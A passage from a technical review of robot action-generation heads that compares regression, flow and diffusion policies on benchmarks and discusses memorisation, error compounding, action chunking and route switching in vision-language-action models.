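OpenVLA-OFT, which has an absolute-error head, averages 97.1 per cent on LIBERO. The flow models π0 and π0.5 average 94.2 and 96.9 per cent in the comparison that Wang and colleagues compiled. These models differ in their backbones and training data, so the ranking doesn't isolate the effect of the head.

Wang and colleagues also trained different heads under matched conditions. On LIBERO, squared-error regression succeeded in 96.0 per cent of runs, flow in 96.3, absolute-error regression in 97.3 and their own quantile head in 99.3. The quantile head executed only the median, so it was as deterministic as a regression head, and its higher success rate must have come from better training of that single output. A version with the same additions but trained only on the median reached 97.5 per cent.

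Regression can also score well when averaging the demonstrated actions is harmless. Wang and colleagues tested their pair of opposite detours with and without an obstacle between them. Without the obstacle, both regression heads succeeded every time because the path down the middle also led to the goal. With it, both regression heads and the flow head failed every time. The flow head's failure suggests that two demonstrations were too few for it to learn two clean routes. Sampling from the quantile head succeeded in 6 or 13 per cent of runs, depending on the sampling rule.

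A high score for regression on LIBERO could therefore mean that the demonstrators agreed, that they disagreed only when the images were dissimilar, or that actions in between theirs also worked. The mode estimate of about 1.01 to 1.03 fits the first two explanations better, but success rates alone don't show which is correct.

Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *A1*, describe an open model with a choice between a flow head of about 400 million parameters and a small regression head trained on absolute error. They value flow for representing complicated distributions of actions, and regression for fitting tasks quickly and suppressing noise. The regression head takes so little compute that the model can predict an action after each layer of the backbone and stop once the predictions settle.

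### Driving with and without a visible route

Ambiguity arises more naturally in driving, because a car at a junction can often go either way. In *Diffusion-2BC*, Machado and Antonelo (2026) compared squared-error regression with diffusion. Both methods used the same image encoder but different components to turn the image features into commands, so the comparison is less strict than that of Pan and colleagues.

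The first test is ambiguous by design. Each picture contains one or more toy shapes, and any point inside any shape is a correct answer. Regression missed the nearest shape by 4.02 units on average and diffusion by 0.68.

In the driving simulator CARLA, the policies received a top-down view of the road. When this view included the planned route, the policies had little left to choose at a junction, but diffusion was still more reliable than regression. Diffusion completed the full test period in all 30 runs, while regression completed 83 per cent of it on average. Something other than the handling of modes must have helped diffusion, as Pan and colleagues would expect, though the policies' different heads could be responsible.

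When Machado and Antonelo removed the planned route from the view, the policies had to choose for themselves at each junction. In the town used for training, regression drove 125 distance units on average before a serious error and diffusion only 52, although regression should have done worst here if ambiguity were its main problem. In a second town that neither policy had seen, diffusion did better, averaging 166 units to regression's 71.

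These route-free results support only tentative conclusions. The researchers chose the checkpoints by how far each one got in the first town, and tested each policy five times from a single starting point. Regression repeated the same path every time, so its five runs amount to one. The diffusion policy also produced one command at a time instead of a chunk, so it could switch between possible actions at every frame.

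A hybrid policy did best in both towns, with 305 and 384 units. Its image encoder was trained with both a regression loss and the diffusion loss, but it drove using diffusion alone. It beat plain diffusion, which suggests that weak image features had limited the diffusion policy more than any inability to represent both turns.

### Do the benchmarks contain too little ambiguity?

These results may reflect the benchmarks more than the robots. Benchmark designers usually fix the task, the objects and the recording method, and a few skilled operators then produce a few hundred clean demonstrations. Everyday work would involve more people, more habits and more ways to do each job.

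Robomimic, the collection that includes Tool-Hang and Transport, allows a partial check because several of its tasks also have recordings from operators of mixed skill. If varied operators were enough to put regression at a disadvantage, flow should score higher on these versions. On Transport, flow scored 52 per cent against regression's 28 with position inputs, but regression led 40 to 32 with images. On Square, another Robomimic task, regression led 94 to 90 with positions, and flow led 90 to 76 with images. However, operators who differ in skill don't necessarily differ in strategy, since a clumsy operator may just take the usual route badly.

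These results may not extend to much larger datasets, because the sparse-data explanation relies on conflicting demonstrations being far apart. As recordings of similar scenes accumulate, more of them will show different actions for nearly the same image, and regression will have to average those actions or switch between them ever more sharply. The navigation tasks are the extreme case, since all the paths share nearly the same image. However, a large dataset might stay sparse if it adds new scenes as fast as new demonstrations.

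The near tie also applies to only some generative policies. Pan and colleagues studied only flow policies because they were popular and widely used in industry. Autoregressive policies have no starting noise to remove, so the scores and the explanation based on noisy corrections may not apply to them.

No one has yet measured how much ambiguity there is in the large collections of real-robot recordings used to train current vision-language-action models. Datres and colleagues leave this to future work, along with a version of their estimator that could work from images alone. Their current program compares readings of the robot's own position, which would be unreliable in a collection where the same arm posture occurs in thousands of different rooms. Pan and colleagues also leave open how much ambiguity arises when one policy learns many tasks.

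## Tests in unfamiliar scenes

In most benchmark scenes, only one demonstrated action fits what the policy observes. In a new scene, none may fit, but the policy still has to output an action. It could adapt its training examples to the new situation or repeat one of them unchanged.

### Replaying a demonstration

In *Demystifying Diffusion Policies*, He, Liu and colleagues (2025) trained Diffusion Policy on 30 demonstrations of a robot arm grasping a cup. They spaced the cup's positions evenly across the workspace but left out a square in the middle. Each position had only one demonstration, so the data didn't include different ways to grasp the cup from the same position. The policy received images from a fixed camera and one on the robot's wrist.

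The researchers then placed the cup between the demonstrated positions, moved it slowly across the empty square, and moved it out of the fixed camera's view. In other tests, they left the cup in a demonstrated position but added unfamiliar objects, changed the lighting, or replaced the fixed camera's image with a picture of a cat or dog.

To check whether the policy was repeating a demonstration, they calculated a similarity score:

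$$S=1-\frac{d_1}{d_{12}}$$

Here $d_1$ is the average distance between the policy's action sequence and the closest sequence in the training data, and $d_{12}$ is the distance between that training sequence and the second-closest. Suppose the two training sequences are 10 centimetres apart. An output halfway between them scores 0.5, one that stays 1 centimetre from the closer sequence scores 0.9, and an exact copy scores 1.

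In every test, the policy almost exactly repeated a training sequence. If it had learned how the grasp depends on the cup's position, a cup halfway between two demonstrated positions should have given a score near 0.5. When the cup stood between four demonstrated positions, the policy used the sequence for one of the four. With unfamiliar images, it tended to repeat the same one or two sequences.

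The score doesn't measure whether the grasp worked. A replayed grasp can succeed if the cup is close enough to its demonstrated position, but otherwise the gripper misses. If the cup is midway between two demonstrated positions 10 centimetres apart, averaging would help, because the average of the two grasps is roughly right. He and colleagues didn't test a regression policy, so their experiment can't show whether one would have interpolated.

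In the tests with the cat and the dog, the picture replaced only one of the two camera images and the cup was still in a demonstrated position. The wrist camera could therefore still provide useful information, which makes the results less surprising. In seven scenes with altered images or added objects, the policy repeated the correct training sequence five times and a wrong one twice.

### The lookup-table hypothesis

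He et al. propose that Diffusion Policy works like a lookup table, finding the training image most similar to the current one by some internal measure and outputting the actions recorded with it. The robot can still react to changes, because each new observation can lead to a different entry.

ALT (Action Lookup Table) is an explicit lookup table built to test whether one would be enough for the task. An encoder compresses the two camera images and the position of the robot's hand into a short code. It is trained to produce similar codes for two distorted copies of the same moment and dissimilar codes for different moments. On the robot, the computer finds the stored code closest to the current one and plays back the actions recorded from that moment on. ALT can flag a scene as unfamiliar if no stored code is close enough.

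ALT and Diffusion Policy both succeeded every time when the cup was in a position from the demonstrations. ALT took 0.009 seconds per prediction and used 45.5 megabytes of memory, while Diffusion Policy took 2.65 seconds and used 5.3 gigabytes. A simpler lookup table that compared raw pixels completed 63 per cent of its runs.

These results show that a lookup table can do this task, but they do not show that Diffusion Policy works as one. In the demonstrated positions, a policy that replays demonstrations makes the same movement as a policy that generalises. The results for cups placed between those positions are better evidence for the hypothesis.

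Pan and colleagues accept that a lookup table may explain success on simple tasks, but they doubt that this explanation extends to harder ones. They tested a nearest-neighbour policy on the high-precision Tool-Hang task, and it succeeded in at most 12 per cent of runs, far less often than flow or regression policies. However, their nearest-neighbour policy blended the actions from five similar states instead of replaying one sequence, so a better lookup table might still succeed.

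### Why larger datasets may behave differently

He and colleagues also trained small diffusion models to generate points on the outline of a star. With 20 training points, a network of about 9.5 million parameters reproduced only those points. With 100,000 points, the same network filled in the whole outline. A network with only 146 parameters oversimplified the shape to something like a hexagon, even with 100,000 points. Memorisation therefore depends on the size of the network relative to the data. Diffusion Policy, which typically has over 100 million parameters and trains on 50 to 200 demonstrations, is large enough relative to its data to memorise.

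More data would also make replay less harmful. Suppose 30 cup positions form a grid with 10 centimetres between neighbours. A new cup can be up to 7 centimetres from the nearest demonstrated position, so replaying the nearest grasp would miss it with many grippers. With 3,000 positions in the same area, the greatest distance would be 0.7 centimetres, and replaying the nearest grasp would look just like generalisation.

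But the number of demonstrations needed rises quickly as more things in the scene vary. If a second object could also be anywhere in that area, covering every combination at the same spacing would take 9 million demonstrations. A policy trained on a large dataset may therefore seem to generalise when one object moves, yet replay a movement from its demonstrations when two objects are in an unfamiliar arrangement. In their robot tests, He and colleagues used only small datasets, and they leave open whether the behaviour persists with larger ones.

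### Staying close to demonstrated actions

Repeating demonstrated actions is a problem when the scene has changed, but it can help when the robot has only drifted off course. Pan and colleagues suspected that this is why flow policies do better on precise tasks, because the policies' errors on held-out recordings didn't explain the advantage. For one network on the Tool-Hang task, increasing the number of flow steps from one to three raised success from 6 to 72 per cent but hardly changed the average squared error on held-out recordings (0.093 versus 0.092), so the difference in success had to come from states that the recordings didn't contain.

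To create such states, they took recorded runs and added small random disturbances to the actions. For each disturbed state, they found the most similar recorded states and collected the actions that went with them. Their off-manifold measure is the distance between the policy's action $a$ and the closest combination of those demonstrated actions,

$$\min_c \|a-Ac\|,$$

where each column of $A$ is one demonstrated action and $c$ contains the weights. In tests on 32 states from Tool-Hang, flow and the deterministic two-step policy MIP stayed closer to the demonstrated actions than regression did. In Push-T, the paths generated with more flow steps went around the side of the block, while those generated with fewer ran into it.

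It is unclear why flow has this advantage. Regression policies are trained on the same actions, and Pan and colleagues could not find a theoretical reason why they should stray further from them.

An unsafe action can still score well on this measure, because the weights can take any value. In the corridor, the average of going left and going right is a combination of demonstrated actions, so it gets a perfect score of zero even though it leads into the crate. An output of all zeros also always gets a perfect score, since every weight can be zero. The measure can detect movements that no combination of nearby demonstrations would produce, but not averaging.

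The measure also can't detect replay. If somebody moves the crate to the left, the most similar recordings may still be those with the crate in the middle, in which case a policy that swerves left into it also gets a perfect score. The measure works only if actions recorded in similar states are still appropriate, which is a reasonable assumption after a small disturbance but not after the scene has changed.

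### How small errors grow during a run

*The Pitfalls of Imitation Learning when Actions are Continuous* (Simchowitz, Pfrommer and Jadbabaie, 2025) proves that small errors can grow very quickly even if the expert always acts the same way in the same state. The proof covers a specially constructed family of control problems in which the expert's actions change smoothly with the state. In these problems, the system returns to its course exponentially fast after a disturbance, both with the expert in control and with no control at all.

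The learner receives $n$ demonstrations, doesn't know how the system responds to commands, and can't practise. It has to produce a smooth policy that depends only on the current state. The policy may add random noise, but the noise must have the same distribution in every state. Simchowitz and colleagues show that a learner can bring the error on the expert's own states down to about $\varepsilon_n=n^{-s/k}$, where $s$ and $k$ are the smoothness and dimension of the function it has to learn. But for every such learner, there is a problem in the family where the expected error over a run of $H$ steps is at least

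$$C\min\left\{1.05^H\varepsilon_n,\ \frac{1}{ML^2}\right\}.$$

Here $C$ is a constant, $L$ limits how steeply the policy's average action changes with the state, and $M$ limits how quickly that slope changes. The factor $1.05^H$ is 131 after 100 steps and about 17,000 after 200. If $s=k$, offsetting the growth over 100 steps would take about 131 times as many demonstrations.

A simplified example shows why deviations can grow. Let $x$ be the robot's deviation from the expert's path and $u$ its correction, and suppose that the next deviation is either $1.05x+u$ or $-1.05x+u$. The demonstrations contain no deviations, so the learner can't tell which formula is correct. For small deviations, a smooth policy's correction is roughly $u=gx$, where $g$ is a constant. Each step then multiplies the deviation by $g+1.05$ or $g-1.05$, and for any $g$, at least one of these factors has an absolute value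 of 1.05 or more.

In this example, the deviation would grow if the policy did nothing, whereas the system in the actual proof settles by itself. The difficulty in the proof is that the policy also has to match the expert on the demonstrated states. A smooth policy that does so responds to nearby deviations in a way that destabilizes at least one of the possible systems.

### Why random policies may suffer less

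A policy whose randomness depends on the state can avoid most of this growth. For example, it could choose between $u=1.05x$ and $u=-1.05x$ with equal probability at each step. The deviation then has an even chance of disappearing or growing by a factor of 2.1. Starting from a deviation of 0.001, 511 runs in 512 have no deviation after nine steps, and the other has a deviation of about 0.79.

If the penalty for a deviation can't exceed 1, the average penalty in this example never rises above 0.0016. A smooth deterministic policy that picked the wrong response could reach a deviation of 1 after 142 steps, and would do so in every run. Randomness therefore lowers the average penalty by concentrating the errors in a few runs. This improves a benchmark score, but the policy can still be dangerous if one bad run can hurt somebody.

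For a broad class of random policies with a smooth average action, Simchowitz and colleagues prove only a weaker lower bound, using an error measure that gives large errors more weight. The error can still grow exponentially at first, but the bound levels off at $\varepsilon_n$ raised to a power slightly below 1. If the power were 0.9 and $\varepsilon_n$ were 0.001, the bound would level off near 0.002, ignoring constants. The argument against smooth deterministic policies therefore doesn't fully apply to diffusion or flow policies, though this doesn't prove that they have smaller errors in general.

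Policies can also avoid the stronger bound by responding abruptly to small changes or by using earlier observations. If the demonstrations cover a wide enough spread of states and the expert corrects deviations, the error from ordinary behaviour cloning with a smooth policy grows at most in proportion to the length of the run. But if the system is unstable without control and has enough dimensions, for some problems no policy can avoid exponential error growth.

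Turning actions into tokens does not by itself stop errors from building up. When actions are discrete from the start, a policy can copy the expert exactly most of the time, and errors grow much more slowly. A robot's commands are continuous, so even a policy that always picks the right token makes a small rounding error, and Simchowitz and colleagues point out that this error can also grow exponentially.

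In a simulation of one of the difficult problems, squared-error regression quickly went off course. As training continued, its error during runs rose even though its error on held-out demonstrations fell. A diffusion policy that predicted one action at a time did better, and executing chunks of four or eight actions reduced the error further. Random commands did better than all the learned policies because this system returns to its course by itself.

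Flow's advantage on the robot benchmarks probably didn't come from randomness, though, since MIP did as well without it. All the policies in that comparison also predicted action chunks, so even the regression policy was outside the theorem's assumptions.

### When the instruction makes no difference

A policy can also replay a familiar task when somebody asks for a different one. Lian, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *LangForce*, trained a vision-language-action model with a flow head on LIBERO, once with the written instructions and once with only the camera images. These were the success rates in per cent:

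| Group of tasks | With instructions | Images only |
|---|---|---|
| Object | 98.8 | 99.6 |
| Spatial | 97.8 | 90.2 |
| Long | 92.0 | 86.0 |
| Goal | 97.4 | 9.8 |

In the first three groups, each scene is used for only one task, so the model can infer the task from the image. In LIBERO-Goal, the same arrangement of bowls, stove and drawer is used for several tasks. The group has ten tasks, so 9.8 per cent is about what a policy would score by picking a task at random.

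Lian and colleagues express the problem as an inequality. If $v$ is the image, $\ell$ the instruction and $a$ the action, then

$$I(\ell;a\mid v)\le H(\ell\mid v).$$

The mutual information on the left can't exceed the uncertainty about the instruction once the image is known. If every scene in a dataset has its own task, that uncertainty is zero, so the model can ignore the text and predict actions just as well. With ten equally likely tasks in one scene, the uncertainty is 2.3 nats, and ignoring the text makes the predictions worse.

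A policy can have a low training loss and still fail in unfamiliar scenes. On two large collections of real-robot recordings, the image-only model reached a loss of 0.13, not far above the 0.08 of the model with instructions. But in simulated scenes that looked different from the recordings, the image-only model's success rate was close to zero.

A model trained with instructions doesn't necessarily use them. In *Not All Features Are Created Equal*, Grant, Zhao and Wang (2026) told π0.5 not to do a task, and it did the task anyway in 96.7 per cent of 30 trials. With the ordinary instruction, it succeeded in 86.7 per cent. The difference of three trials could be chance, but the model clearly didn't act on the word "not".

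The wording does have some influence, as the same researchers found when they replaced the instruction with an empty one. The table gives success rates in per cent:

| Model | Action head | Object, normal | Object, empty | Goal, normal | Goal, empty |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenVLA-OFT | Regression | 100 | 96 | 98 | 12 |
| π0.5 | Flow | 91.0 | 31.6 | 92.6 | 5.8 |
| X-VLA | Flow | 100 | 60 | 94 | 10 |
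| GR00T N1.5 | Flow | 93 | 70 | 97 | 0 |

All four models depended on the instruction in LIBERO-Goal, where the image doesn't show which task to do. They differed much more in the Object group. There, the score of SmolVLA, a smaller flow model, fell from 89.2 per cent to zero when the instruction was empty. Missing information can't explain this drop, because Lian and colleagues' model scored almost perfectly on the same group without text. A more likely reason is that an empty instruction is unlike anything in the training data.

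A simple classifier could identify the kind of instruction with over 99 per cent accuracy from the activations (the numbers the network calculates) in a late layer. The network therefore contained this information, but it often had little effect on the robot's movement.

### Objects in new places

Grant and colleagues suspected that these models store movements as fixed positions in the workspace. They recorded the activations in π0.5's action head during one task, then inserted them while the model was doing another task in a different scene. Across 1,968 simulated episodes, the robot followed the recorded task's path 99.6 per cent of the time, even though that task's objects weren't there.

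This is weaker evidence for replay than it seems. The researchers replaced the activations in layers 16 and 17 of the 18-layer action head, so the current camera images could do little to change the result. In tests on a real arm, they also moved the target object 10 to 15 centimetres from its recorded position. The arm went to the old position in all 50 trials with the inserted activations, but went to the object's new position without them. The activations therefore contain specific positions, but the policy normally updates them when an object moves.

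This updating often fails in simulation. Grant and colleagues cite tests by Zhou and colleagues (2025) in which slightly moving the objects reduced success on every LIBERO task to zero for both OpenVLA, an autoregressive model, and π0, a flow model. The newer π0.5 reached at most 38 per cent. Both kinds of action head failed completely, so the choice between them can't be the main cause. Success rates don't show where the arm went, so the tests don't establish that the failures were replays.

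### Comparing action heads in changed scenes

A limited search found no test from 2026 that compares policies differing only in the action head when objects, positions or cameras change. The closest is a test by Lian and colleagues in which a real robot arm had to put a coloured block into a box. The last column shows the results for red, a colour that was not in the demonstrations.

| Model | Action head | Familiar colour | Red |
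|---|---|---|---|
| OpenVLA | Autoregressive | 6 of 30 | 0 of 30 |
| π0.5 | Flow | 25 of 30 | 7 of 30 |
| QwenGR00T | Flow | 21 of 30 | 2 of 30 |
| LangForce | Flow | 25 of 30 | 9 of 30 |

OpenVLA did worst, but it also had trouble with familiar colours, so its result with the red block is weak evidence about autoregressive prediction. QwenGR00T and LangForce use the same backbone, but LangForce adds a training term that rewards the model when its internal action features help to predict the instruction. It did better than QwenGR00T with both familiar and unfamiliar colours, but even LangForce failed in 21 of 30 runs with the red block. Changing the colour doesn't change the movement the arm has to make, so most of these failures probably came from not recognising the target.

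Lian and colleagues also list results for models trained on real recordings and tested in SimplerEnv, a simulator whose images look different from those recordings. OpenVLA-OFT, which has a regression head, averaged 41.8 per cent over four tasks. π0 averaged 53.1 per cent, and π0.5 and GR00T N1.6 both averaged 57.1 per cent. These averages seem to favour flow over regression, but they come from different papers, and the models differ in more than their heads. The ranking also changes between tasks. When stacking one block on another, OpenVLA-OFT succeeded in 30 per cent of runs and GR00T N1.6 in 5.5 per cent.

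On RoboCasa, a simulated kitchen benchmark, a regression head averaged 48.8 per cent success, two flow heads 47.8 and 43.9, and the autoregressive FAST head 39.0, all with backbones from the Qwen3-VL family. However, the test scenes closely resembled the training scenes, and a model trained without instructions reached about 45 per cent. Repeating the comparison with the objects moved would separate the effect of the head from that of the backbone. Recording where the arm went in each failed run would show whether it had returned to an old position, stopped between two options or missed.

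## Whole runs: committing, switching and hesitating

A policy that predicts a new chunk every half second predicts 40 chunks in a 20-second run. Near the crate, it could switch sides each time it predicts a new one.

### When the first move settles the side

If 60 per cent of the recordings go left and 40 per cent go right, a policy that samples afresh each time chooses left with probability 0.6 while the robot is still at its starting position. Two successive choices therefore disagree 48 per cent of the time, as two independently predicted tokens would with the same probabilities.

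Usually the first chunk moves the robot, and its new position makes one side more likely. How much more depends on how far it moved compared with the variation among operators. Suppose that, where the first chunk ends, the recordings that go left are on average $m$ centimetres left of the centre line and the others are $m$ centimetres right of it. Both groups scatter around their average with a standard deviation of 10 centimetres. By Bayes' rule, an ideal policy whose robot is on the left-hand average continues left with odds of

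$$\frac{0.6}{0.4}\,e^{2m^2/10^2}$$

to one. On the right-hand average, the exponent is negative. Averaged over both sides, the probability of switching falls steeply:

| Sideways movement in the first chunk | Second chunk takes the other side |
|---|---|
| 0 cm | 48% |
| 5 cm | 36% |
| 10 cm | 12% |
| 20 cm | 0.03% |

Very short chunks are therefore risky near a fork, because each one moves the robot too little to rule out the other side. A robot that switches sides after 5 centimetres appears to hesitate. It soon returns to the centre line, where the odds are 60:40 again, but it is now closer to the crate.

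The calculation assumes that the policy can observe the effect of its last choice. It can't do this if it received its latest image before the robot moved sideways, or if the scene looks the same whichever option the robot is carrying out.

### How often policies switch

The claim that diffusion policies commit to one side within each run goes back to Chi and colleagues in 2023. They explained that the policy predicts all the actions in a chunk together, so the actions fit each other. This doesn't explain why two chunks generated from separate noise would commit to the same side. Their illustration also shows only 40 steps, or five chunks if each has eight steps, the length that worked best on most of their tasks.

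Newer papers treat switching as a separate failure. *Conditional Trajectory Peaks* (2026) calls it "cross-chunk mode stitching", and *SEAM* (2026) traces it to the independent noise drawn for each chunk.

In *Execution-Aligned Progressive Noise for Consistent Asynchronous Replanning in Generative Robot Policies*, Wu, Liu and colleagues (2026) measured how often policies switch routes between successive action chunks. They used a simulated obstacle course from the D3IL benchmark, where each route around an obstacle is easy to identify. With an ordinary diffusion policy, 3.97 per cent of successive chunk pairs changed route at the same obstacle. Even at this low rate, about a third of runs would contain at least one switch if each run had ten such pairs and the switches were independent.

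One remedy for switching is to reuse noise from the previous action chunk. The method shifts that noise forward by the number of steps the robot has executed, mixes it with fresh noise, and also gives the shifted noise to the network as an input. This reduced switching to 3.17 per cent and raised the number of successful runs from 351 to 379 out of 480. The policy was also trained with the mixed noise and the extra input, so the drop in switching may not explain the whole gain.

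*ElevateHead* (Yang, 2026) goes further by making the choice only once. The method sorts the demonstrated paths into groups and trains a network to recognise states where they branch. At the first such state, if the network's probabilities are spread over at least two options, the method draws one group and passes it to the policy at every later step. On a simulated two-route task with widely varying starting positions, an earlier version often failed to make this choice and switched routes 1.38 times per run when it predicted a new chunk at every step. Loosening the test for making the choice reduced switching to 0.35 times per run. With ten-step chunks, the same change raised success from 74 to 91 per cent.

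The earlier version also drew a new group whenever the arm seemed to have stalled. In the simulated kitchen, this rule fired about four times per run, because handling an object moves the arm very little. The version without the rule completed all four jobs in 45 per cent of runs, 22 percentage points more than the earlier version. Yang attributes the gain to dropping the rule.

However, a robot that never reconsiders can't respond to a blocked route. When Yang put an unseen wall across a route, every sampling policy, including ElevateHead, succeeded in only 33 to 48 per cent of runs.

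### How long to follow a chunk

The simplest protection against switching is to execute more of each chunk before predicting again. In *Adaptive Action Chunking at Inference-time for Vision-Language-Action Models*, Liang, Wang and colleagues (2026) varied this number for GR00T N1.5, which predicts 16 steps. The table shows success rates in per cent:

| Steps executed | RoboCasa | LIBERO |
|---|---|---|
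| 2 | 47.0 | 90.2 |
| 4 | 56.2 | 92.6 |
| 8 | 61.2 | 94.7 |
| 12 | 60.2 | 94.2 |
| 16 | 59.7 | 94.1 |
| Adaptive | 62.0 | 95.0 |

Switching could explain the low scores with two steps, but so could pauses in the demonstrations, which can leave a policy stuck.

The adaptive version samples several chunks at once and uses how much they differ at each step as a measure of uncertainty. It stops executing the chunk where the average uncertainty rises most, subject to a minimum length. This method did only slightly better than the best fixed length. At a fork, the samples also differ when both routes are fine, so the rule might shorten the chunk where a new choice is most likely to change the route.

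Predicting more often can help a regression policy. On the D3IL obstacle course, Yang found that squared-error regression never succeeded when it executed ten steps per prediction and always succeeded when it executed two. A slight drift to one side probably determined which way the policy went. Frequent prediction isn't a reliable fix, though, as the tissue-grasping experiment showed.

Long chunks are worse when something unexpected happens. In *Bidirectional Decoding* (2024), Liu, Hamid and colleagues tested VQ-BeT, a successor to the Behavior Transformer, on Push-T while adding random disturbances to the robot's movements. These are the success rates in per cent:

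| Method | No disturbance | Medium | Strong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Execute the chunk before predicting again | 64.0 | 26.9 | 13.0 |
| New chunk at every step | 48.9 | 38.3 | 29.5 |
| New chunk at every step, averaged with the last | 52.6 | 35.7 | 18.4 |
| New chunk at every step, Bidirectional Decoding | 54.4 | 45.3 | 31.7 |

Following the chunk was clearly better than predicting afresh when there were no disturbances, but it succeeded less than half as often when disturbances were strong. The last two methods are meant to combine quick reactions with a steady choice.

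### Averaging overlapping predictions

If the policy predicts 16 steps and the robot executes only one, the next chunk contains new predictions for the other 15. With *temporal ensembling*, introduced with ACT, the robot executes an average of all the predictions for the current step. This smooths out small differences between chunks.

It can also bring back the averaging that generative policies are supposed to avoid. At the start of the corridor, the average of ten separately sampled chunks leads into the crate 82 per cent of the time. ACT has less of this problem because it doesn't sample, so its successive chunks usually agree.

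In tests with Diffusion Policy, Liu and colleagues found that averaging did well on several tasks but lowered performance on two of seven. Averaging also slows the robot's reactions, because a sudden correction takes effect at only half strength at first when the new and old predictions have equal weight. This delay may be why averaging did so badly under strong disturbances, though the researchers suspect the cause was that successive chunks followed different strategies.

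### Bidirectional Decoding

Bidirectional Decoding chooses a new chunk that continues the last one instead of averaging chunks. At every step, it samples 16 candidates from the main policy and another 16 from an early, poorly trained version of that policy. It gives each candidate from the main policy two scores. The first is the candidate's distance from the previously chosen chunk over the steps they share, which can also serve as an alarm signal. The second rewards similarity to the main policy's other samples and distance from the poorly trained version's samples. The robot executes the first action of the candidate with the best total.

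In the corridor, this makes it easy for the robot to keep to one side. Even if it is following the less common route, which each candidate has a 40 per cent chance of taking, the chance that none of the 16 candidates continues along it is only 0.03 per cent.

On seven simulated tasks with Diffusion Policy, Bidirectional Decoding improved performance by 32 per cent compared with taking a single new sample at every step. Adding temporal ensembling raised the gain to 46 per cent, which suggests that averaging helps once successive chunks follow the same strategy. On a real robot picking up a moving cup, Bidirectional Decoding succeeded at least twice as often as the other methods. With VQ-BeT, it increased computing time per prediction from 13 to 26 milliseconds.

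Preferring the old plan can be a disadvantage when something unexpected happens. Suppose the robot planned to go left, somebody steps into that route, and 5 per cent of the policy's samples still go left. There is a 56 per cent chance that at least one of the 16 candidates goes left, and the first score favours any that do. The second score may outweigh this, but it compares candidates only with the samples closest to the previous chunk.

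### Real-time chunking

Large models add another difficulty, because the robot keeps moving while the model computes the next chunk. *Real-Time Execution of Action Chunking Flow Policies* (Black, Galliker and Levine, 2025) gives the example of a robot whose current chunk takes it above an obstacle, while the next chunk takes it below but arrives seven steps late. Jumping to the new chunk causes very high acceleration, and averaging the two chunks produces poor actions.

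Their method, *real-time chunking*, makes the new chunk continue the old one. The computer estimates how many steps the robot will execute before the new chunk is ready and fixes those actions. It then generates the rest to fit, much as image software fills in a missing part of a picture. At each stage of turning noise into actions, a correction pulls the new chunk towards the old one. The pull is strongest for the fixed actions, weakens over the remaining overlap, and is zero where the old chunk ends. Fixing only the first few actions often wasn't enough, because the rest of the chunk could still switch to a different strategy.

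The researchers tested the method with π0.5 on six tasks for a two-armed robot, including lighting a candle with a match. Extra delays of 100 and 200 milliseconds did not reduce throughput with this method, but they slowed the robot when it paused for each prediction. With temporal ensembling, the arms oscillated so strongly at these delays that the robot's protective stop switched them off. The researchers didn't count changes of strategy, so it is unclear how much of the benefit came from preventing them.

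Real-time chunking increased the model's computing time from 76 to 97 milliseconds. *Real-Time Robot Execution with Masked Action Chunking* (2026) criticises this increase because it may reduce performance, and proposes training the policy for the delay instead. At 20 milliseconds per action, a delay of six steps prevents the robot from responding to a new image for 120 milliseconds, and a delay of 16 steps for 320 milliseconds. Any policy that computes while the robot moves has such a delay, but real-time chunking also pulls new actions towards the old plan, which can weaken the response that follows.

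Even when the start of a chunk is fixed, the rest still depends on fresh noise. On a simulated swimming task, Wu and colleagues linked the noise between chunks in a version of real-time chunking built into training, which raised its success rate from 46.6 to 76.9 per cent. The task has no separate routes to count, so the gain may come from smoother movement as well as steadier choices.

### Errors between subskills

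Long chunks also fail when the robot has to move from one part of a task to the next, for example from approaching an object to grasping it. Yu, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *When to Switch*, found these transitions by looking for abrupt changes in the demonstrated actions. They then gave π0.5 recorded states from VLABench, a simulated manipulation benchmark, and compared its predictions with the operators' actions. Errors were generally larger at transitions than at other actions equally far into the chunk, and the gap was wider for chunks of 20 steps than for those of 10.

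These errors are more about timing than the choice of route. If some operators close the gripper at the tenth step and others at the twelfth, a policy that closes it at either step will sometimes differ from the recording without doing anything wrong. The measured error therefore includes harmless variation between operators.

But timing does affect success. The researchers trained the model to predict when transitions would occur and to use this prediction when generating each action chunk. With 20-step chunks, success on VLABench rose from 28.1 to 33.0 per cent. Shifting the predicted timing by one step in either direction lowered success to about 30 per cent. On a real robot that already used real-time chunking, successful runs rose from 24 to 33 out of 50, but this difference could be due to chance.

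### Look-alike states and memory

These methods don't help much if the current image doesn't show what the robot has already done. A robot holding a slice of bread may need to put it in the pan or return it to the plate, and the two situations can look almost identical. Demonstrators remember which step they are on, but a policy that receives only the latest image may choose again with every chunk of actions.

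*IntentVLA* (Lian, Yu and colleagues, 2026) introduced AliasBench, a set of 12 simulated tasks with such look-alike states. In the ambiguous parts of these tasks, about half of the closest matches between images required different next movements. A flow model that received only the current image averaged 9.0 per cent success. Adding the last four images raised this to only 10.4 per cent, probably because they were too similar to each other to be informative. Using four images spread over the last 16 raised it to 28.1 per cent.

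The proposed model, IntentVLA, uses a separate network to summarise recent images and reached 45.8 per cent. It did best when an object's path showed where it had come from, at 74.7 per cent, and worst on handovers between two arms, at 17.0 per cent.

When Liu and colleagues gave a diffusion policy a somewhat longer history of observations on the Push-T task, it performed better, but a much longer history made it perform worse. They suspect the policy had learned accidental patterns in the past observations.

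A robot can also track its stage in the task instead of storing images. Larchenko, Zarin and Karnatak (2025) used this approach in the system described in *Task adaptation of Vision-Language-Action model*, which won the 2025 BEHAVIOR Challenge, a competition with 50 simulated household tasks. They divided each task into 5 to 15 stages and trained the model to predict the current one. In one task, the robot looks the same when it lifts a radio as when it puts the radio back.

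The computer keeps the last three predictions. It advances one stage if at least two of them are for the next stage, or if all three are for the stage after that. It goes back one stage only if all three are for the previous stage. In a run of the radio task, the model sometimes predicted stage 9 when the robot was still near the beginning. The rules don't allow such a jump, so the policy continued to receive the correct stage.

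The rules delay the robot when it has to repeat a stage. Each prediction covers about two thirds of a second of movement, so going back one stage takes about two seconds even if every prediction is correct. But stage predictions can also help the robot recover from failed grasps. If the gripper closed at a stage where it had never been closed in the demonstrations, the computer treated this as a failed grasp and opened the gripper. This rule roughly doubled success on selected tasks where failed grasps were common.

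The winning system met 26 per cent of the goal conditions on average, and wrong action sequences remained a common cause of failure. Larchenko and colleagues' example shows that stage tracking can separate look-alike states. They did not test how much each component contributed, so the competition score doesn't measure the benefit of stage tracking.

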